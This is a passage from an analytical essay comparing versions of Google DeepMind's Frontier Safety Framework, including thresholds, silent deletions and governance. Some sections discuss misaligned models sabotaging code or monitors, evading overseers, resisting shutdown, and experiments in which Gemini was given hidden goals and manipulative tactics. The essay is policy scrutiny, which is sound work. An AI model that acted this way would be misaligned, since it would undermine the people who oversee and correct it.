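### The condition in the Overview

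In the February post, Google DeepMind used the collective-action argument only to call for joint effort. In the Overview of version 2.0, it also said that its own adoption of the protocols may depend on other developers, a condition that was not in version 1.0.

The argument is also broader in the Overview than in the post, which applies it to security. The Overview begins with "certain mitigations" that lose much of their value if others don't apply them, but by the end of the paragraph the condition covers "the protocols described in this Framework", which include the tests and the safety cases. The argument doesn't justify this broader condition, because even if a competitor skips its tests, Google DeepMind learns just as much from its own about whether its next model can help to build a chemical weapon.

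The company may have meant the condition to cover only the security level for models that can fully automate AI research. That is the only level it says the whole field "must" take on, and the one where the precautions would be most burdensome. This narrower condition would be fairly easy to defend, but the company doesn't limit it this way in the text. Nor does it say who would decide whether other developers' protocols are similar enough, or whether it would tell anyone if it decided they weren't. Still, "may" doesn't mean "will", and the company wrote in the post that it had already applied the Framework to Gemini 2.0.

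The post also left out a qualification that appears above the table of CCLs. The company might adjust a recommended security level if, for example, a model is not meaningfully different from widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". It makes sense not to guard weights when anyone can download something equivalent, but harm can take a long time to show up. If another developer released a model at the CBRN level in March and nobody had used it in an attack by April, the company could already cite it as a reason for weaker security.

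### The entry for a broken link

Version 2.0 ends with a short list headed "Updates and changes". Under "Past versions", it gives the date of version 1.0 and a link to it. Under "Corrections and non-substantive changes", it has one entry, dated 21 March 2025, about Google DeepMind fixing an incorrect link to the web page of Google's AI Principles. The list has no heading for substantive changes, and it does not mention the changes to the autonomy domain or the testing schedule.

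Logging the repaired link was good practice, though it looks a bit absurd. Zhu found nine cases in which AI companies had replaced a published framework file with a different text under the same label or at the same address, and two of those involved material changes. The entry gives readers some assurance that nothing else in version 2.0 changed after February. It also shows that Google DeepMind had a place to record dated edits and was careful enough to use it for a trivial one. The company could have listed the substantive changes since version 1.0 there in perhaps a dozen more lines.

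### What a side-by-side reading found

Mowshowitz, an outsider, identified several changes without such a list by comparing the two versions. He called version 2.0 a step forward overall, and welcomed the section on deceptive alignment, the link between CCLs and security levels, and the new passages on governance and disclosure. He counted the loss of the testing interval among the "smaller steps backwards". He also wanted the company to keep the old idea of preventing access altogether, though he understood why it thought the new procedure covered it.

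He found the security levels too low, and asked why Google wouldn't already be at RAND's level 2 for every model worth deploying. A commenter who wrote as someone inside Google replied under Zvi's post that "we totally are", and that the next level up would take some work. If that's accurate, Google already met the recommended level for three of the five misuse CCLs. The same commenter said the Framework still didn't cover AI that manipulates people because work on persuasion was under way but "just didn't make the publication cut this time". These unsigned remarks are weak evidence of company policy, but as with version 1.0, some of the most direct answers readers got came from a comment thread.

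A blog post is a summary and can't be expected to cover every edit. The old text also stayed online. Google DeepMind linked to it from the footnotes and the closing list of version 2.0, and AGORA keeps a copy, marked as defunct (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). The two versions total sixteen pages, so readers can easily compare them, which suggests the company was not trying to hide the changes.

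This is a fair defence of the post but a weaker one of the Framework itself, which had room for a list of changes. It also doesn't excuse the lack of reasons. Zhu credits an earlier assessment of twelve companies, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), with the point that outsiders can't tell adaptation from weakening without changelogs. For example, anyone who compares the two versions can see that the testing interval is gone, but not whether the company had found a better way to decide when to test or just wanted more freedom. Google had promised in Seoul to give the reasons for changes as well.

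## September 2025: the changes Google DeepMind announced and the reasons it gave

Google DeepMind released version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, less than eight months after version 2.0. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it the company's "most comprehensive approach yet" to severe risks. The three lead Google DeepMind's work on security, responsibility and AI safety. Their post announced four changes: a CCL for harmful manipulation, safety cases for some models used only inside the company, "sharpened" CCL definitions, and a fuller account of how the company assesses risk. A passage about version 3.1 was added to the post later.

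### A threshold for manipulation

The new CCL is for a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Neither earlier version of the framework had a CCL for this.

In the post, Google DeepMind justified the critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation by saying that it "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. This explains why the company could write such a threshold, but not why it had come to see manipulation as a severe risk.

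The post links to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), in which El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues distinguished rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade their decisions. They considered the process of manipulation harmful in itself, so a fitness coach who shames a client into exercising wrongs the client somewhat, even if the client ends up healthier. They thought existing safeguards put outcomes ahead of this kind of harm, so they mapped the psychological mechanisms behind manipulation for developers to target.

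The CCL is defined by outcomes. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months after version 3.0, explains this by saying that the Framework is concerned with capabilities. The company therefore took its concepts from the 2024 paper but based the threshold on the kind of harm that the paper was meant to look beyond. It is fair to say that the CCL "builds on" the paper, but "operationalizes" overstates how closely it follows the paper's approach.

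Later experiments suggest that the choice was sensible. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, or read information cards if they were in the control group, and rated their view again. They could also act on their view, for example by committing money. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, and in one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used such tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded, so counting them would be a poor way to tell how dangerous a model is.

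The same experiments show how hard the CCL is to measure. Researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they used mild stand-ins, such as changing which dietary supplement somebody prefers. A chatbot's success at that is weak evidence about whether it could severely harm a society. Their measure of success also counts people whom the model persuaded with good arguments.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind labelled the CCL "exploratory", called the research "nascent" and warned that the threshold might change substantially. The September post has none of these caveats, but King (2026) called the CCL exploratory the following March in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*.

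The company recommended RAND's security level 2 for such a model, arguing that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. But slow harm can also be hard to see. El-Sayed and colleagues had pointed out that a chatbot can persuade people over long conversations, in steps that are sometimes too small to notice.

### Safety cases for internal use

The second change closes much of a gap in version 2.0, which didn't require a safety case for a model that only Google's staff used. If a model reaches a machine learning CCL, a governance body now has to approve a safety case before any "large scale" internal deployment as well as before external ones.

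Flynn and colleagues gave two reasons related to misalignment. A model this capable might act in ways that nobody directed, and the company would probably be using it to develop and deploy other AI systems. If thousands of copies of a model were writing and testing the code for its successor, and the model had aims of its own, it could weaken the monitoring software or skew experimental results, even if the public never had access to the model. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google named sabotage of code, research and decisions as the main ways in which a misaligned model could cause severe harm.

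These are the best reasons in the post. They are specific to the change and explain why the change covers the machine learning CCLs but not, for example, the CBRN one, where the main worry is that an outsider will use the model to help make a weapon.

The company did not define "large scale". The term could refer to the number of staff, the number of copies or the amount of computing power, so it's unclear whether a dozen researchers running thousands of copies would need a safety case. Smaller deployments and further development of the model don't require one.

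### What "sharpened" meant

Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had sharpened the definitions "specifically to identify the critical threats" that call for the strictest governance and safeguards, but they gave no examples. The table compares the four version 2.0 CCLs that the company rewrote. "Uplift" means help beyond what an attacker could get without generative AI.

| CCL | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
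|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Cuts the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
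| Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1, now "acceleration" | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Has sped up AI progress substantially from "historical rates" |
| Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1, now "automation" | Can fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with humans who use AI tools | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

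If "sharpened" means "made more precise", it fits only the last row. The new automation CCL specifies whose work the model has to automate, which Google can check by looking at its own teams, although "any team" could mean every team or just one. The other three definitions became less precise because Google removed the tenfold cut in costs and the doubling of AI progress, and replaced "mass casualty event" with the vaguer "severe scale".

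There is still a good case for defining the misuse CCLs by harm. The company had admitted in version 2.0 that it was "not clear to what extent" its CCLs would translate into real-world harm. A cost threshold can overstate or understate the danger. One model might cut the cost of a million-dollar attack to $100,000, but only against systems that defenders can quickly repair. Another might cut costs only fivefold, but for a kind of attack that thousands of criminals want to carry out. The old cyber CCL would have covered only the first model, although the second is probably more dangerous.

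Google made roughly this argument in the Gemini 3 Pro report, writing that it now assessed the expected harm from its models more directly "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". It could have included the argument in the September post in one sentence. Its biology tests illustrate the problem with looking at capability alone. Google treats the kind of knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, and when experts tried to get real help from Gemini 3 Pro, it mostly saved them time.

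However, outsiders can't check a threshold of this kind. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. That tripling would probably count as a substantial increase under version 2.0. The additional expected harm is 20 deaths a year. Whether this is "severe" depends on a cut-off that the company hasn't published, and the probabilities depend on reference scenarios that it doesn't describe in the Framework. Google itself called its estimates of CBRN harm "highly uncertain" for lack of historical data.

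Other companies' frameworks have similar problems. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and the assessors gave "severe" as an example of a word that companies use without measurable conditions. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also found that companies often leave their risk thresholds implicit and don't base them on measurable evidence of harm. Google DeepMind's new definitions are about harm, but they aren't measurable. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company still hadn't explained where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins in its April 2026 revision.

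Google DeepMind could have defined the CCL by harm and kept the number as an example of what would normally be enough to meet it. It evidently still found costs a useful measure, because its cyber tests on Gemini 3 Pro were meant to estimate how much the model would cut attackers' costs.

It's harder to say whether the new misuse definitions are looser. They are tighter in two respects, neither of which the post mentions. The CBRN level now covers attackers with medium resources. Google DeepMind also now compares cyber uplift with a world without generative AI, rather than with 2024 AI tools, so help that those tools already gave attackers counts towards the threshold.

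The first results under the new definitions are weak evidence of the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold before the update. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that did better on some biology tests, did not reach it "under the updated FSF", which Google described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Google didn't say whether the newer model would have reached the old threshold, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the redefinition. Google kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution. Gemini 3 Pro did reach the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had.

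The first machine learning CCL has a different problem, because its new definition isn't about severe harm. The definition no longer has an example or a fixed baseline, so "historical rates" could mean the rate in 2020–2024 or the rate just before a new model arrived. Suppose AI progress had a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2024, AI tools have since raised it to 1.6, and a new model raises it to 2.2. Progress is then more than twice as fast as in the first period but less than 40% faster than in the second.

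The company also dropped the word "can" from this CCL, so a model reaches it only once somebody has used it to speed up AI progress. Unlike the old wording, this fits badly with the new rule on internal deployment, which requires a safety case before large-scale deployment. A model would probably have to be in wide use inside Google before it could accelerate progress that much, and by then the large-scale deployment would already have happened. The company's alert thresholds, and its assessments of whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL, provide some protection, but the rule requires a safety case only for CCLs that the model "has reached".

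"Sharpened" might instead mean "narrowed", which fits the post's description of singling out critical threats. In that case, fewer models would reach a CCL, and protections for models below that level would matter more. Flynn and colleagues added that the company continues to apply safeguards before models reach CCLs, which it promises in the Framework to do "where appropriate".

### Deciding what risk is acceptable

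Finally, the post announces a more detailed description of risk assessment, including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but gives no reason for the change.

In version 2.0, the company said it intended to test its models "regularly". It now says it assesses each new frontier model for its first external deployment, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It uses automated benchmarks, for example at the end of a training run, to decide whether a later version needs a new assessment. The added detail is valuable because outsiders can check whether a newly released model comes with an assessment, although they can't check what counts as "material".

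Google DeepMind also explained why it may rely partly on its own experience to judge whether a model has reached the machine learning CCLs. With other risks, an attacker might work much harder than the company's testers to draw out a dangerous ability, so the tests have to be conservative. The company doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is useful evidence. The argument is sensible for a leading laboratory, though it relies on the company noticing and acknowledging that its own research has sped up.

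The acceptance criteria are less explicit than the post suggests. A model that reaches no CCL counts as posing an acceptable level of severe risk, so the redrawn definitions now determine which models pass without further argument. For a model that reaches a misuse CCL, the test is close to circular. The company considers whether safeguards have reduced the risk to "an appropriate level", based partly on whether they have reduced it to "an acceptable level".

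Other considerations are more substantive, such as how widely the company will deploy the model and whether comparable public models have weaker safeguards. But if two companies both make this comparison, each could use the other's weak safeguards to justify its own. The assessors of the twelve frameworks warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis". So it has described how it will reach a decision but hasn't set a limit on the risk it will accept.

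### A post about strengthening

The section of the post headed "Key updates to the Framework" has about 380 words, of which roughly 280 are about manipulation and misalignment. One twenty-word sentence covers the rewriting of four existing thresholds, followed by the reassurance about earlier safeguards. Flynn and colleagues gave nearly the whole definition of the new manipulation CCL but did not quote the old or new wording of any rewritten threshold.

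Google DeepMind disclosed that it had changed the definitions and gave a purpose for the change, so the redefinition as a whole counts as explained, but the individual edits don't. Someone who read only the post wouldn't know that the Framework had ever mentioned a tenfold cost reduction, or that the company had removed it.

The title makes this worse because "Strengthening" implies that the whole revision made the framework stronger. Google DeepMind (2025) had given its February post a neutral title, "Updating the Frontier Safety Framework", although the subtitle promised stronger security. "Strengthening" is accurate for the manipulation CCL and for internal deployments, but the company offered no evidence that the new definitions were stronger, and under that title "sharpened" naturally sounds like "tightened". The September subtitle, about "expanding our risk domains and refining our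 risk assessment process", leaves out the existing thresholds, and the post doesn't mention anything the company deleted.

### What reporters picked up

Most coverage led with the risks that models might manipulate people or resist being switched off. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) took the second risk from the post, where Flynn and colleagues wrote that models might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". Version 3.0 doesn't mention shutdown. It refers more generally to models that become difficult to control, a risk that version 2.0 already covered. ZME Science's *Google DeepMind is now warning that AI models could resist shutdown* nevertheless described "shutdown resistance" as a new category in the Framework.

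A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants. The post didn't mention these tests, which support "operationalizes" better than the 2024 paper does. Axios also pointed out that OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of risk categories earlier that year. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* added that OpenAI would still monitor for manipulation after releasing a model. The comparison makes Google DeepMind's addition look more significant than the post does, because a major competitor had recently done the opposite.

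iTnews also used the Framework itself, reporting the recommended security level for automated AI research and the plan to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks. But it repeated that the company had "sharpened" its risk assessment without comparing the definitions. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) went further and wrote that the refinements would clearly separate routine concerns from the most consequential threats, so that governance would begin "at the right time". That is more than the company had claimed, and with "severe" undefined it's hard to see how anyone outside could confirm it. None of the four outlets reported that the numbers had gone.

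## Changes in version 3.0 that the September post left out

Version 3.0 is sixteen pages long, up from nine in version 2.0, and Google DeepMind rewrote or rearranged most of the text. The table lists the most important changes that Flynn and colleagues either didn't mention in the September post or didn't present as changes. It leaves out the redefined CCLs, which the post described as "sharpened".

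| Version 3.0 compared with version 2.0 | Direction | Where mentioned | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CCL for cheap, automated attacks on weakly defended organisations | Probably looser | Nowhere | None |
| No statement that the CCLs are conservative | Unclear | Nowhere | None |
| No mention of putting deployment or development on hold | Looser | Nowhere | None |
| No approval of response plans and no named councils | Looser | Nowhere | None |
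| A misalignment section that is "illustrative only" | Looser | In the new text, but not as a change | Yes |
| No control evaluations | Looser | Nowhere | None |
| Weaker safeguards on other companies' models may count in favour of deployment | Looser | In the new text, but not as a change | Yes |
| Safety cases that "may be updated" after release, in place of "will be updated" | Looser | Nowhere | None |
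| No condition that adoption may depend on other developers | Tighter | Nowhere | None |
| An approved safety case before any external deployment, in place of general availability only | Tighter | In the post, but not as a change | None |
| Yearly updates and a check on whether the company follows the Framework | Tighter | In the new text, but not as a change | None |
| Examples of security measures at each level | Tighter | In footnotes, but not as a change | None |
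| No list of future work and no credits | Unclear | Nowhere | None |

Readers can recognise these as changes only by comparing the two versions, so all of the changes count as silent, even where the company gives a reason for the new rule.

### The missing cyber threshold

In version 3.0, the company dropped a CCL for models that drastically cut the cost of cyber attacks on organisations with weak security, for example by fully automating the attacks. It kept version 2.0's other cyber CCL, for help with "high impact" attacks, but dropped the footnote that gave examples of them, such as large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure.

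Suppose a model lets a gang attack 50,000 small firms a year, at a cost of about $20,000 to each. The total damage is $1 billion, but no single attack would have counted as "high impact" by the old examples. This model would almost certainly have reached the old CCL. Whether it reaches the remaining CCL depends on whether the company adds up the damage from many small attacks, which the Framework doesn't specify.

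The deletion is defensible. Google DeepMind had already noted in version 2.0 that people with limited expertise can carry out such attacks without AI. It had also recommended the same security level for both cyber CCLs, so the deletion doesn't change the recommended protection for the weights. It may have expected a threshold based on harm to cover the worst mass attacks anyway. But it used a footnote to explain why it removed the autonomy domain in February, and it gave no similar explanation this time.

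The company also stopped calling its CCLs "conservative", a word that presumably meant a model would reach them somewhat before it became truly dangerous. Dropping the word may simply be accurate, since the new misuse CCLs are defined by severe harm itself and leave less margin. The alert thresholds still give some warning, but the margin became more important in the same revision, because a model that reaches no CCL now automatically counts as acceptable for further development and deployment.

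### The end of the "hold" sentence

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said it "would" put a model on hold or take other steps if protections weren't ready. Version 2.0 changed "would" to "may", and version 3.0 doesn't mention a hold. The omission was probably deliberate. In version 2.0, the next sentence, about models still far from a CCL, began with "Conversely". Version 3.0 keeps that sentence without "Conversely", so someone apparently removed the sentence about holds and then edited the one after it to fit.

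The new criteria for acceptable risk partly replace it. METR updated its comparison of twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and still listed Google DeepMind among the nine with conditions for halting deployment and the eight with conditions for halting development. It quoted these criteria as evidence for both.

That seems right for deployment, because a model that has reached a misuse or machine learning CCL can't go to outside users until a governance body accepts its safety case. It is generous for development, because the company lists examples of when it will consider a model's risk acceptable but doesn't say what it will do if a model fails to meet them. It also doesn't require deployment safeguards for further development, which leaves only security. The company can judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

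Suppose Google's security is at RAND's level 3 when a model in training becomes able to automate AI research, a capability for which Google recommends level 4. If a competitor also protects a comparable model at level 3, Google can call its security adequate and continue training. Microsoft's policy, which METR quotes in the same comparison, is much plainer. It states that if Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment".

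The old sentence also applied earlier, to models that had set off an alert but might not have reached the CCL. It didn't commit the company to anything, since a response plan only "may" have involved a hold, but readers, and perhaps staff, could see from it that stopping was one of the normal options.

### Who approves what

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might approve a response plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), an outside comparison of companies' plans, describes the company's governance by quoting the sentence that names these bodies. In version 3.0, the company refers only to "the appropriate governance function" or "the appropriate corporate governance bodies".

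Version 3.0 also dropped an approval step, which matters more than the loss of the names. The company had introduced the names with "such as", so it could always have used another body, and it might reasonably not want to revise the Framework whenever it reorganises a council. Under version 2.0, a governance body had to approve the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Under version 3.0, the company still draws up a plan at that point, but it needs the governance function's approval only when a model has reached a CCL and the company wants to deploy it. When Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold two months later, Google may well have asked a council to approve its response, but the Framework no longer required that.

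Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and was one of the five main developers of version 2.0, has described the decision-making more concretely than version 3.0 does. Speaking for himself on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, he was asked whether his team could veto a model. He disliked the question because it treats the safety team and the company as adversaries, but he said that his team's role is advisory. If he sees a problem, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agrees, she recommends against the launch. If Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision is final. Version 3.0 doesn't specify who can block a deployment, and according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, neither does the April 2026 version.

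### Misalignment as an illustration

Flynn and colleagues presented the September revision as an expansion of the company's work on misalignment. The revision did expand that work for models that reach a machine learning CCL, but it weakened the separate section on models that might undermine human control. The company now describes that section as "illustrative only" and doesn't set security levels or criteria for acceptable risk there. Its stated reason is that the approach is still new and will probably change substantially.

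Version 3.0 also uses softer wording about automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In version 2.0, the company wrote that it believed such a monitor "is an effective mitigation" for models at the first misalignment level. Version 3.0 calls it "one possible mitigation". The company had called the whole approach exploratory from the start, so the newer wording is arguably more honest.

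The company cut the passage on how developers could use safety cases and control evaluations to argue that a model is safe, and its reason is harder to see. The passage also made the second misalignment level more precise, because a model reached that level once the monitor could no longer pass a control evaluation. Version 3.0 still describes that level but no longer connects it to a test.

Some of this material has a counterpart in the machine learning section, where a safety case has to address whether a model could get around its safeguards. This covers a stealthy model only if it is also good enough at AI research to reach a machine learning CCL, so a model that is very good at evading its overseers but mediocre at research wouldn't need a safety case on these grounds.

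The company still seems to trust control, even though it took this kind of argument out of the Framework's section on misalignment. Ten weeks after version 3.0 came out, Shah, the head of the responsible team, said that the company would probably use control to make its medium-term case for Gemini's safety, at least for misalignment and use inside the company. Wiblin, the host, reported the remark in his summary of the 80,000 Hours interview.

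### The role of competitors

On the opening page of version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption of the Framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. In version 3.0, it removed this condition and kept only the argument that some protections work best when the whole industry applies them. This is probably the most valuable tightening in the revision, because the Framework no longer gives the company an excuse to stop testing its models if a competitor stops testing its own.

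Competitors' behaviour now plays a larger part in the detailed rules. When Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may consider whether another company's public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards. It reasons that "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low" in that case.

This is a good argument if people who want to misuse a model could get the same help elsewhere, but it is weaker if Google's safeguards fail in different cases from a competitor's. Suppose the competitor's model blocks 60% of attempts to get help with an attack, and Google's blocks 70%. With only the competitor's model available, 40% of attempts succeed. With both available, an attacker can try the second model when the first refuses. If the safeguards fail independently, both models block only 42% of attempts (0.6 × 0.7), so the success rate rises to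 58%, even though Google's model is safer. If every trick that works on Google's model also works on the competitor's, the release adds nothing. Google would need to test how much the failures overlap before calling the marginal risk low, and the Framework doesn't mention such a test.

The company also rewrote its example of when it might accept weaker security for a model's weights. The old example was a model no more capable than widely available ones that had not been shown to play a part in severe risks. The new one compares the model with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied" and drops the condition about severe risks. It therefore no longer excludes a comparison with a poorly protected model that criminals had already used in a serious attack.

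In deployment decisions, Google DeepMind considers other companies' safeguards only for models that reach a misuse CCL. Leaving this comparison out for models that reach a machine learning CCL makes sense, because another laboratory's weak monitoring doesn't make it any safer for Google to use such a model in its own research. The comparison on security applies to both kinds of CCL.

The company removed a vague condition that could have excused it from the whole Framework and added narrower ones that can lower particular protections. This seems like an improvement for testing. It may not be one for safeguards and security, because the old condition was only a warning about what might happen, while the company uses the new comparisons in deciding whether a model is acceptable.

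### Stricter rules that the post passed over

Version 2.0 called for an approved safety case only before general availability. Version 3.0 requires one before any external deployment of a model that has reached a misuse or machine learning CCL. Flynn and colleagues wrote in the post that "we conduct safety case reviews prior to external launches", which sounds like existing practice. It may have been, but the written rule had been narrower, and readers of the post would assume that only the part about internal deployments was new.

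Version 3.0 loosened the rule for updating a safety case after release. In version 2.0, the safety case "will be updated" through further test attacks and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it "may be updated" if post-release monitoring shows a need. A governance body must now review any material update, which is an improvement, but the company decides whether to make one. If nobody notices misuse, the original safety case can stand even after researchers have found new ways around the safeguards.

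The company also promised to update the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. In version 2.0, it had promised only periodic reviews. Each time, it will assess whether it has followed the Framework and whether the Framework is still appropriate for managing "systemic risk", a term from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Axios reported on launch day that the company updates the document at least annually, but described this as a habit, not a new promise.

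The check on adherence could be very useful, because outsiders mostly see what the company plans and rarely whether it followed the plan. But the company didn't promise to publish the result. Version 3.0 also omits, without replacing it, the statement in both earlier versions that the company would "publish substantive revisions as appropriate". That promise was weak, and the company has published its revisions anyway.

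Version 3.0 also improves the footnotes by again giving examples of security measures. Version 2.0 had replaced the company's own lists of measures with references to RAND's levels. In the new examples, level 2 may include secure storage and the detection of suspicious activity, level 3 adds measures to stop any one person from gaining access alone, and level 4 may include isolating the weights. The examples aren't binding, but they give outsiders something specific to ask about.

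### "Past Updates and Changes"

Section 5.3, the last section of version 3.0, is titled "Past Updates and Changes". Its two lines give the dates of versions 2.0 and 1.0, with links to them. It doesn't list any changes.

This is slightly less than the company offered before. Version 2.0 had two footnotes explaining changes from version 1.0, and a corrections heading at the end that listed a fixed link. Version 3.0 has neither. Apart from the links in section 5.3, it never refers to version 2.0, so someone who reads only version 3.0 can't tell which rules are new.

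Even specialists can lose track of the changes. METR's December update quotes a definition of machine learning risk under version 3.0 that comes from version 2.0. That definition covers only misuse, but in September the company broadened the category to include the danger that a model could undermine human control. The mistake is a small one in a long, careful document covering twelve companies, but a list of changes would have made it easier to avoid.

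The company also removed its list of future work. It had completed part of it, for example by adding manipulation as a domain. Another item said that models able to speed up AI research might require measures "beyond security and deployment mitigations", so that society could keep adapting to such models. Internal safety cases don't go beyond those mitigations, because they are a check on deployment. Without the list, readers can't tell whether the company is still working on such measures or has dropped them.

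Google DeepMind also removed the acknowledgements and named no contributors in version 3.0. In version 2.0, it had named the people who developed the Framework and thanked seven outside organisations for their input, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. In the post, it mentions "ongoing collaborations with experts across industry, academia and government", but doesn't say whether any of the seven organisations saw a draft or what they thought of the deletions.

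### What staff have said since

Nobody at Google DeepMind seems to have publicly explained the individual edits. Within days of version 1.0's release, a staff member answered detailed questions in a comment thread. The nearest equivalent for version 3.0 is Shah's interview with 80,000 Hours, where he discussed what such documents are for but didn't go through the September changes.

Shah argued that AI companies shouldn't make firm commitments, because the best course of action changes as research advances. For example, he said that two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to add more alignment research to training data so that models could help with that research. He said the prevailing view was now closer to the opposite, partly because a misaligned model could learn from such material how to evade its safeguards. A company that had committed to the old view would now have to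 break its word or do something it thought harmful.

He also said that Google is "very paranoid about commitments" and about anything it says it is doing, which he thought made its statements easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. He thought the first Framework, which critics had called weak, gave the public a more accurate picture of what the company would do.

Shah's argument may explain some of the deletions. If staff ask of every sentence whether the company is ready to keep doing what it describes, they might well remove the names of councils, change "will be updated" to "may be updated", and cut the passage on what developers "should" do about control evaluations. But Shah didn't apply his argument to these edits, and it supports keeping the company's practices flexible more than it supports leaving changes unannounced. If the company had changed its mind because of new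 research, it could have said so.

Shah came closer to explaining the rules on testing. He argued against requiring dangerous-capability tests before every release, because launch schedules are tight and the requirement would push staff to make the tests quick. He preferred thresholds with a safety buffer, so that a test done on the previous model, or done a month earlier, can still be good enough. Version 3.0 likewise allows the company to rely on an earlier risk assessment that is "still appropriate". Shah said the company had taken this approach since the Framework first appeared. The principle was the same, but the company had removed the testing interval that let outsiders work out the size of the buffer.

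He would prefer independent experts to check in detail what companies do. He singled out Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic of version 1.0, for reading governance documents closely and "pulling out individual sentences". Unexplained deletions make this scrutiny harder, because a reader who notices a missing sentence still has to guess whether the practice behind it has changed.

### Concealment or brevity

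A general plan to conceal retreats is unlikely, because the company also left several improvements out of the post. These included the promise of yearly updates and the wider rule on external deployments, both of which would have fitted well under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The company also linked to the old version, where anyone could find the missing sentences, and gave its reasons for two of the looser rules in the new text.

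Leaving out the removal of the condition about other developers could easily have served the company's image. To take credit for the removal, the company would have had to remind readers that its adoption of the Framework had been conditional, which the February post hadn't mentioned. This omission is therefore weaker evidence of an innocent oversight than it first appears. The other unannounced improvements don't show that every omission was innocent either, since a company can forget to mention one change and prefer not to mention another.

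The company may also have left changes out to keep the post short, since most readers wouldn't have wanted all thirteen rows of the table. But even a short summary should include the most important changes. Whether the company might stop developing a dangerous model is surely more important than the fuller description of risk assessment, which got a paragraph. Brevity is an even poorer explanation for the omissions from the Framework itself, where the company put only links in the section for past changes.

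A more likely explanation is that the company saw each version as a fresh statement of its current approach, and nobody was responsible for explaining what had been removed from the previous one. This would explain why both improvements and retreats went unmentioned. It would also fit the caution Shah described, since staff would have to check a list of changes like any other public statement. But this is a guess, and the missing reasons are no less of a problem if it is right. If Google is as careful with its wording as Shah believes, somebody there probably knows why the sentence about holds was removed.

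## The claim that revisions drew on lessons from use

Google DeepMind attributed its revisions partly to experience with using the Framework. It called version 1.0 a pilot, and Dragan and colleagues aimed to have it "fully implemented by early 2025". In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it had implemented the Framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, and that it was publishing version 2.0 "as a result of this work". In September, Flynn and colleagues wrote that version 3.0 incorporated "lessons learned from implementing previous versions".

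If these claims are true, they could justify changes that would otherwise look like retreats, such as the loss of the fixed testing intervals.

### What a checkable claim would contain

Readers could check such a claim if the company named the lesson, the model or test it came from, and the clause that changed as a result. To take a hypothetical example, Google DeepMind could have written that most of the new abilities it found in Gemini 2.0 came from fine-tuning, so it had dropped the rule tying tests to effective compute. Readers could then have asked to see the results, judged whether they supported the conclusion, and asked why the company had also dropped the three-month rule for fine-tuning.

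Google DeepMind named no lesson from using the Framework in either announcement. In February it named a model but didn't connect the model to any clause. Its phrase "this work" also covered its collaboration with outside experts, so it didn't quite claim that using the Framework had led to the changes. In September it named no model or test.

### Little to learn from by February 2025

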